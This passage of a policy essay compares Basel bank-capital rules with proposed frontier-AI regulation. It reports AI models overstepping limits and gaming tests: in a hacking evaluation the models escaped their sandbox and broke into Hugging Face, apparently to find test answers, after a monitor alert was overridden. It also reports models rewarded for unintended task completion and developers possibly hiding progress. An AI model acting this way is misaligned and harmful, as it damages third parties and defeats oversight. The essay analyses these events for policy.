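Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the end. Its main capital ratio was 14.1% at the close of 2022, even though customers had withdrawn 138 billion francs of deposits in the last three months of the year, after a series of scandals and losses. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for about 3 billion francs, and wrote off about 16 billion francs of its bonds that counted as capital. Unlike shareholders' money, which absorbs losses automatically, these bonds absorbed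 them only after a trigger or an official decision.

The Committee had described part of the problem 45 years earlier, in a 1978 paper summarised by Esho and colleagues. It recommended supervising banking groups as a whole, but warned that a group's total capital can hide a weak parent bank. If a group has 20 million francs of capital, but 15 million is in a foreign subsidiary whose regulator won't release it, the parent has only 5 million to meet its own losses. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, from 2028 at the earliest.

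### Planned reforms and forgotten crises

The market-risk rules of 1996 began as a planned extension of Basel I, and Basel II was also a planned revision. Basel II lowered capital requirements for many large banks shortly before the financial crisis, which shows that a reform written in calm times can loosen the rules. It probably did little to cause the crisis, since its most advanced approach became available in Europe only in January 2008 and the largest American banks were still using Basel I.

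Many crises have led to little change in the rules. Esho and colleagues list at least 15 episodes of market stress since 2009, from a sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010 to the tariff shock of April 2025. Hardly any led to a new Basel standard. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the Committee postponed the last part of Basel III, a response to an earlier crisis, by a year. According to the BIS, the Asian crisis of 1997–98 mainly produced new institutions, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum (later the FSB).

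A crisis seems to affect the timing and strength of a reform more than its content. Officials had worked on risk weights before the debt crisis created political support for them, and American regulators had used a leverage ratio for decades before Basel III included one. People who already have a finished draft therefore have a large advantage in shaping the rules when a crisis creates demand for them.

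### Why rules weaken

The cost of a capital requirement appears in banks' accounts every year, but its benefit is hard to see because it consists of crises that don't happen. After a long calm period, bankers can point to the cost, and supervisors have no recent failure to cite in response. The officials who handled the last crisis have often retired by then. Esho and colleagues add that people tend to credit the calm to better technology, such as more sophisticated models, and conclude that old risks have gone away.

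Past crises can also drop out of the data banks use to model risk. A value-at-risk model estimates future losses from recent prices, so its estimate falls after a quiet year even if the bank holds the same assets. Basel 2.5 dealt with this by requiring a second estimate based on a year of severe stress, such as 2008. If a bank's ordinary estimate is 40 million francs and its stressed estimate is 100 million, a multiplier of three on each gives a capital requirement of 420 million. If calm markets then halve the ordinary estimate, the requirement falls by a seventh, to 360 million. Without the second estimate, it would have fallen by half, from 120 million to 60 million.

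Fading memory is only part of the reason rules are loosened after a crisis. In March 2026, only three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed weaker rules than Basel III. A change of government mattered more than fading memory. Mehta gives another case. In 2023 American regulators tightened the procedure for labelling financial companies as systemically important, and in 2026 they proposed partly reversing that change. Some loosening is also justified, because rules written in a hurry contain mistakes.

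### A buffer that grows in a boom

Basel III also includes a counter-cyclical buffer, which is meant to make banks prepare for losses while times are good. A national authority can require banks to hold this extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, then release it when losses arrive so that banks can absorb them without cutting back sharply on new loans.

The guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority divides all lending to households and companies by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero for a gap of up to 2 percentage points and reaches its usual maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Between those limits,

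Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 170% of GDP and the trend is 164%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 57 million francs would need another 712,500 francs of capital. Authorities normally give banks up to a year to meet an increase, but a reduction takes effect at once.

The guide is only a starting point, because the gap can be misleading. A long boom raises the trend, which makes later lending look normal. Suppose credit then falls to 150% of GDP while the trend is still 170%. Lending could grow by more than 20% of GDP before the guide suggested any buffer, unless the trend fell in the meantime.

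Authorities can also ignore the guide. The Federal Reserve adopted the rule in 2013 and kept the American buffer at zero for the next ten years. Britain had a buffer of 1% when the pandemic began and cut it to zero in March 2020. The cut was useful even though the shock had nothing to do with a lending boom. Several countries now keep some buffer in place even in normal times, so they can release it whatever the cause of the next crisis.

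### Mehta's capability surge index

Mehta would tighten controls on frontier AI when capabilities advance unusually fast and relax them when progress slows. His main guide would be the Capability Surge Index, which measures recent growth in the combined effective compute-at-risk of the most important developers. He would measure that growth over weeks to a few quarters because AI changes faster than bank lending. Two faster signals would supplement the index. One is whether models cross dangerous-capability thresholds that the regulator has named in advance, and the other is how quickly AI agents improve on standard tests. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it, which Mehta calls "guided discretion".

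He argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. That is a reasonable answer to the political problem, but the comparison with lending has a flaw. A lending boom ends in losses, which the buffer absorbs, and the risk then falls as borrowers repay or default. A pause in AI progress leaves existing models as capable as before. A regulator could safely relax limits on the pace of new development during a pause, but not the safeguards on dangerous models already in use.

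Because Mehta scores autonomy relative to the industry leader, the index could also miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, their relative scores would not change, and neither would the index unless compute or reach grew too. The two faster signals would have to detect the surge. Mehta also acknowledges that developers who expect tighter rules might rush to cross a threshold early or hide their progress.

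### Was the Hugging Face breach AI's Herstatt?

Herstatt's failure was well suited to prompting reform because it did visible harm in another country and exposed an undeniable gap in supervision without bringing down the financial system. An equivalent AI accident would hurt people outside the developer's country, have a cause that experts agreed on and do limited damage.

The leading candidate for such a crisis in AI is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned down. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

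Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified the models five days later. In August, OpenAI admitted in a technical report that it had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks in unintended ways.

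California law did not require OpenAI to report any of this, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test the company was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company did inform the European Union's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law required this breach to be reported but might not cover future ones.

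*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported one such case, and Google confirmed three after a newspaper asked about them. The case most like Herstatt is probably in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics website on 18 June. The public learned of it on 24 September from the prime minister, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. No personal information was exposed, but no international rule specified whom a company had to tell, or how soon, when its model entered a foreign government's system.

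These incidents only partly meet the Herstatt test. The harm was limited and the reporting gap is clear, but experts still disagree about whether the cause was careless engineering or something harder to fix. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said soon after the breach that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

### The proposals that cite it

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, citing the breach as one reason. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

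However, the draft is dated 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out, so the sponsors had written it before anyone announced the breach. That may explain why the bill's reporting duty would probably not have applied to the breach they cite. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain serious events, and only when these occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

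Because of the breach, another congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama and California issued subpoenas. Dempsey cautions in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that much of the wider activity "may be churn".

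Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants fewer new rules than some lawmakers do. He called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the kill switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. In September he said that existing hacking laws were probably sufficient (Bolt 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*).

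The first international rules to come out of these incidents will probably cover reporting and containment, not how dangerous a model is allowed to be. After Herstatt failed, the Basel Committee settled who should supervise what within eighteen months, but took more than twelve further years to agree on capital requirements. A much larger accident in the meantime could overturn this forecast by pushing governments straight to limits on the models themselves.

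### Years for rules, months for models

On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20's finance ministers about frontier AI. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks, and he asked governments to support safe release of models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). He said many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of such models (The National, 2026). The FSB has no authority over AI developers. Its warning matters mainly because finance ministers listen to the FSB, and because it came before any AI accident had caused a financial crisis.

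Basel 2.5, the quickest response to the 2008 crisis, took ten months to agree and more than three years to apply. By contrast, OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for release ten weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though it delayed the launch over safety concerns. Three substantial AI bills were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every nine months, it will fall by three-quarters in that time, and by about 95% in the 3.3 years that Basel 2.5 needed.

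Companies can act much faster. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. But a company can end a voluntary pause just as quickly, and its competitors don't have to pause too.

### Should governments wait for warnings?

The banking record partly supports waiting for events before writing rules. Small failures show which problems are real and persuade governments that would otherwise refuse to act. Lieu argued in August that the continuing hacks made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026)). Hashim and colleagues think politicians moved within a few months from vague statements to detailed bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Rules written too early may also fix the wrong problem or, like Basel II, rely too heavily on methods untested under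 stress.

The objection to waiting for a crisis is that the first serious AI failure may be too large to learn from, especially since AI has no counterpart to a central bank's emergency lending. Small failures also don't always come first. Hacking incidents are frequent and leave records, but if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no public sign of it before the attack. A long run of harmless incidents could even make people less worried, as calm years do in banking.

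Waiting is therefore more defensible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or loss of control, if developers must report their near misses. In either case, governments can prepare the rules and emergency powers in advance. The SAFE draft partly does this, because the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, long before most of its other measures.

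## Did the Basel standards make banks safer, and where does the comparison with AI fail?

Banks hold much more capital than they did before the 2007–09 crisis, and the Basel standards are probably part of the reason. It is harder to show that the standards have made crises rarer. AI rules would have to work without several things that bank supervisors rely on.

### More capital, but not clearly fewer crises

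The most detailed assessment is the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), which draws on data from 377 banks in 26 jurisdictions, mostly for 2011 to 2019. Between 2011 and 2021, banks' common equity rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, and their leverage ratio rose from about 3.5% to 6.5%. The leverage ratio doesn't depend on risk weights, so banks can't have achieved the whole increase in the first ratio by using models that understate risk. Most of the increase came from new capital.

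To link the increase to Basel III, the Committee checked whether banks that started with less capital improved more after their country proposed its rules. They improved slightly more. A bank that started with a ratio of 6% would gain about 0.7 percentage points more over five years than one that started at 10%, or 0.18 points for each point of difference. Some of this may have happened without any new rule, because banks with unusually low ratios tend to move back towards the average. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the general rise, which was much larger. Basel III may have caused it, but investors and national supervisors also wanted safer banks after the crisis. A comparison within Japan gives some further support for an effect of Basel III. Internationally active banks there, which had to follow Basel III, raised their ratios more than domestic banks, which did not have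 to.

Investors also seem to have seen banks as safer after the reforms. The yearly cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell more for banks that started with less capital. For each percentage point less capital, it fell by a further 0.07 percentage points over five years, or $7,000 a year on $10 million of debt. This result comes from only 46 banks, and the Committee found no similar effect from the leverage ratio or the liquidity rules. It found little sign that the reforms had reduced total lending, although banks with little capital may have lent less than others.

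The Committee acknowledges that the period it evaluated included no banking crisis as severe as that of 2007–09, and that its comparison was not a randomised experiment. Banks came through the Covid-19 pandemic well, but governments were supporting the banks' borrowers. The evaluation was published three months before Credit Suisse, which was still meeting its capital requirements, had to be rescued.

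*Bank Capital* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2011) compared the quarterly share returns of 381 banks in 12 countries from 2006 to early 2009, before and during the financial crisis. Before the crisis, a bank's capital made little difference to its returns. During the crisis, large banks with more Tier 1 capital relative to their total assets did better. Each extra percentage point of this ratio was associated with a quarterly return about 0.5 points higher, or 0.7 after Lehman Brothers failed. For the same banks, the risk-weighted Tier 1 ratio had no statistically significant relationship with returns.

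So during the crisis, the ratio that regulators relied on was less informative to investors than one that ignored risk. Demirguc-Kunt adds in the World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations* that many of the rescued banks had appeared to meet their capital requirements shortly before the crisis and even during it. The study supports the Committee's later decision to add a leverage ratio. But share prices reflect what shareholders expect to lose, which differs from the chance that a bank will fail or the damage its failure would do.

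The longest historical record gives the least support to the idea that more capital prevents banking crises. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) assembled bank balance sheets for 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2015. Capital fell from around 30% of total assets in the late nineteenth century to between 5% and 10% after the Second World War. The paper found that countries did not have more crises when their banks held less capital. Capital two percentage points higher went with a crisis probability 0.34 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 5% a year. Fast growth in lending was a much better warning sign, as was heavy borrowing from sources other than depositors in the post-war years.

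More capital probably does not cause crises. Banks may hold more capital when their loans are riskier, which would hide any protective effect. Jordà and colleagues controlled for several measures of risk, and the link between capital and crises hardly changed. When they tried to isolate changes in capital that came from past profits, the link turned slightly negative but remained very weak. Their preferred explanation is that lenders in a boom don't see the danger, so having more of their owners' money at stake doesn't make them more careful.

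Capital made a large difference once a crisis had begun. Five years after a recession with a banking crisis, output per person was about 9% lower than after an ordinary recession if banks had started with below-average capital, and about 3% lower if they had started with more. Credit also recovered faster where banks were better capitalised. Jordà and colleagues still support capital requirements, but as a way to limit the damage from crises.

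None of these studies can show what would have happened without Basel, because nearly every country with large banks adopted the standards at about the same time. The United States had its own minimum capital requirement before 1988, and many governments would have tightened their rules after 2008 whatever the Committee did. Basel III probably left banks better able to absorb losses, which probably makes crises less costly, but the evidence does not show whether it makes them less frequent.

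### Lending outside the banks

Making banks safer may not make the financial system safer if the risk moves elsewhere. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracked the ownership of large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Banks that ran short of capital sold their shares of these loans, and investment funds and other non-banks bought many of them. Non-banks held about 23% of a loan on average, and 3.25 percentage points more when the capital of the loan's lenders was one standard deviation lower. The American version of Basel III left some banks with unexpected capital shortfalls, and they also responded by selling loans.

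Unlike the conduits of the early 2000s, the buyers were independent of the banks and took on the risk themselves. But they had no insured deposits and little access to central bank lending. In 2008, borrowers whose loans had more non-bank funding found it harder to renew them, and the prices of those loans fell further. The effects were worst where the non-banks depended on funding that could be withdrawn quickly. Irani and colleagues don't conclude that the shift was harmful overall, because non-banks may make credit cheaper in normal times.

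Non-banks held 51% of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). That figure exaggerates the problem, since it includes pension funds and insurers, and rising share prices explain much of the recent growth. Non-bank activities with bank-like weaknesses, such as investors who can withdraw at short notice, accounted for about 15% of the world's financial assets, or $76 trillion. Banks also lend to non-banks, so some of the risk returns to them. Regulators have no common definition of private credit, meaning loans that funds and similar lenders make directly to companies, and can't measure it consistently. The Basel Committee's evaluation left out such indirect effects, so nobody has a full account of the reforms' benefits and drawbacks.

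Strict rules for frontier developers could likewise push customers towards smaller developers and openly released models, which regulators know less about. How many customers switch will depend on how closely these alternatives match frontier models.

### No accounts and no record of losses

A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so if it invents a loan of 10 million francs, it must also invent an entry on the other side of its accounts. An auditor can also ask the supposed borrower to confirm the debt. Auditors still miss frauds, as they did at BCCI, but a bank has to make a false figure agree with many others. If an AI developer understates how autonomous its model is, there is no borrower or second ledger to check the claim against. Training compute is a partial exception, because a company that rents out chips keeps its own records.

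This makes banking's remedies for gaming, such as the output floor, less likely to work as well in AI. It does not weaken the forecast that developers will plan their training and testing around any demanding threshold. If anything, they will be more tempted to do so when false figures are hard to catch. The forecast that early rules will use a few broad tiers also still holds, because placing a model in a tier takes less precision than calculating a ratio.

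Regulators also have no long record of AI losses from which to set risk weights. Suppose 50 frontier models have each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. If each model independently had a 6% chance of causing one that year, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty. The same record would also be consistent with a risk of 0.1%. More years of data would help less than they do in banking, because next year's models will differ from this year's.

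For now, this rules out an AI version of Basel II, in which companies' own statistics determine their requirements. An AI version of Basel I remains possible, since the Committee chose its five risk weights in 1988 largely by judgement. The gap also strengthens the case for starting incident reporting early. Mehta notes that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how closely the largest banks were connected. He would start collecting equivalent data for AI, such as which developers share base models, training data, cloud providers or testing tools. A government coordinator would look for patterns that no single company can see, such as several developers reaching a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time.

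### No market price and no emergency lender

Investors constantly reassess large banks, and supervisors can see those assessments in share prices and the cost of default insurance. No market prices the danger an AI developer poses in this way, because its shareholders would bear little of the harm.

Markets were poor judges of banks too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Jordà and colleagues found that bank shares typically did well in the years before a crisis. Still, banks that lose investors' confidence eventually have trouble borrowing, while AI developers face no such limit on the danger they create. Disclosure alone will therefore probably do less to enforce an AI standard than it did to enforce Basel. Forecasts that rest on government power, such as control over chips or market access, are unaffected because they do not depend on investors.

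AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can often stop a bank run because it can create as much money as depositors ask for. If a dangerous model spreads or an attack technique works on many systems, no single resource will stop it. Governments and companies would have to disconnect systems, cut off users and repair flaws one at a time.

Mehta proposes preparing some of this in advance. Expert groups would agree on immediate responses for each type of threat, and developers would write plans for shutting down or retiring dangerous models. The banking precedent is the "living will", in which a large bank explains how the authorities could wind it down. Writing such a plan can reveal which services depend on a model before anyone has to switch it off.

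AI has no emergency lender, so we can less safely assume that its rules will develop as Basel's did, through a series of failures that the system survives. The forecast that the first international rules will cover reporting and containment still holds, and these measures matter more when a failure is hard to stop.

### Attackers and military rivals

Partial adoption of a safety standard would protect less against AI misuse than against bank failures. Borrowers who default are rarely trying to bring down the bank, but someone planning a cyberattack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If nine of ten equal-sized banks became safer, most of the banking system would be safer, whereas if nine of ten developers with equally capable models adopted a standard, the attacker would use the tenth developer's model.

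This doesn't make an agreement among American allies less likely, but it would make one less useful. An agreement could still reduce accidents at the companies that joined, including escapes from test environments. It would do little to prevent misuse if a comparable model were available elsewhere. The FATF's money-laundering standards are a closer precedent for that problem, because they also deal with people who look for the country or company with the weakest controls.

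Military rivalry is the most serious difference between banking and AI. China has belonged to the Basel Committee since 2009, so rivals can agree on technical rules. But a well-capitalised Chinese bank does not threaten the American military, whereas a Chinese model that finds flaws in software might. A country that expects to lose a military lead could reject a rule even if it costs both countries the same amount of money. Each government would also worry that the other was secretly continuing restricted work, and being deceived would be far more harmful than in banking.

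The forecast that China might join on terms like those Germany won in 1988 is therefore one of the least secure. Germany was worried about its banking rules rather than its defence. Rivalry does much less to weaken the forecasts that a joint American and British standard will spread to allies and that Washington will use export controls mainly against threats to national security. It may even make that use of export controls more likely.

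### Can AI borrow the function without the form?

Mehta accepts most of these differences, but thinks AI rules can serve the same purpose as the Basel rules without copying their form. Risk weights make requirements stricter as danger grows, and a rule with three tiers and a set of tests can do that without any accounts.

This is a good reply for the parts of the Basel system that don't need precise measurement. Governments can agree on a common reporting format, place heavier duties on the largest developers and limit how far a company may rely on its own assessment. The reply is less convincing where protection depends on accurate numbers. Mehta acknowledges that his metrics are estimates built on other estimates, that AI may change too fast for supervisors to exercise judgement, and that the American agencies he has in mind are not inclined to enforce such rules. The ratios and tiers could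 then look rigorous and reassure people without making anyone safer.

The median bank in Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues' sample had capital equal to 11.9% of its risk-weighted assets, well above the 8% minimum. A supervisor who trusted that figure had little reason to worry about the typical bank.

Mehta would test his metrics through exercises in which one team simulates a threat, such as an insider stealing a model or an attack on its training software, and another responds. Organisers would measure how quickly the response began and how long the intruder went undetected. These exercises would show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model with a high score is more dangerous than one with a low score. To test that, researchers would have to record scores in advance and compare them with later incidents and near misses.

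Until someone has done this, a regulator could require more safeguards when a model scores badly but not remove any when it scores well. A misleading score could then do much less harm, though developers would object that they gained nothing from scoring well, and some safe models would carry unnecessary restrictions.

### Aircraft certification and nuclear inspection

Aviation is a better precedent for deciding whether to release a dangerous model. A manufacturer must convince a regulator that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and nobody has to convert the remaining danger into a capital requirement. Independent investigators also publish the causes of accidents, so other manufacturers can learn from them.

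Certification is still vulnerable to industry influence. The American regulator had delegated much of its work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, which shows that other countries can act when the manufacturer's home regulator hesitates. Certification works best when engineers understand how a design can fail and the design changes slowly, and neither is true of frontier models. Approval before release would also come too late for a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

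Nuclear inspection deals more directly with military rivalry. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with a country's records, so they have something like a balance sheet to audit. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that exempted the leading powers in the same way would leave out the United States and China, where most of the danger lies.

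The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a closer comparison. Each side destroyed a class of missiles and let the other's inspectors visit its bases. The inspectors looked for large objects that were hard to hide or replace. Large clusters of AI chips are somewhat similar, but a model is a file, and anyone with access can copy it.
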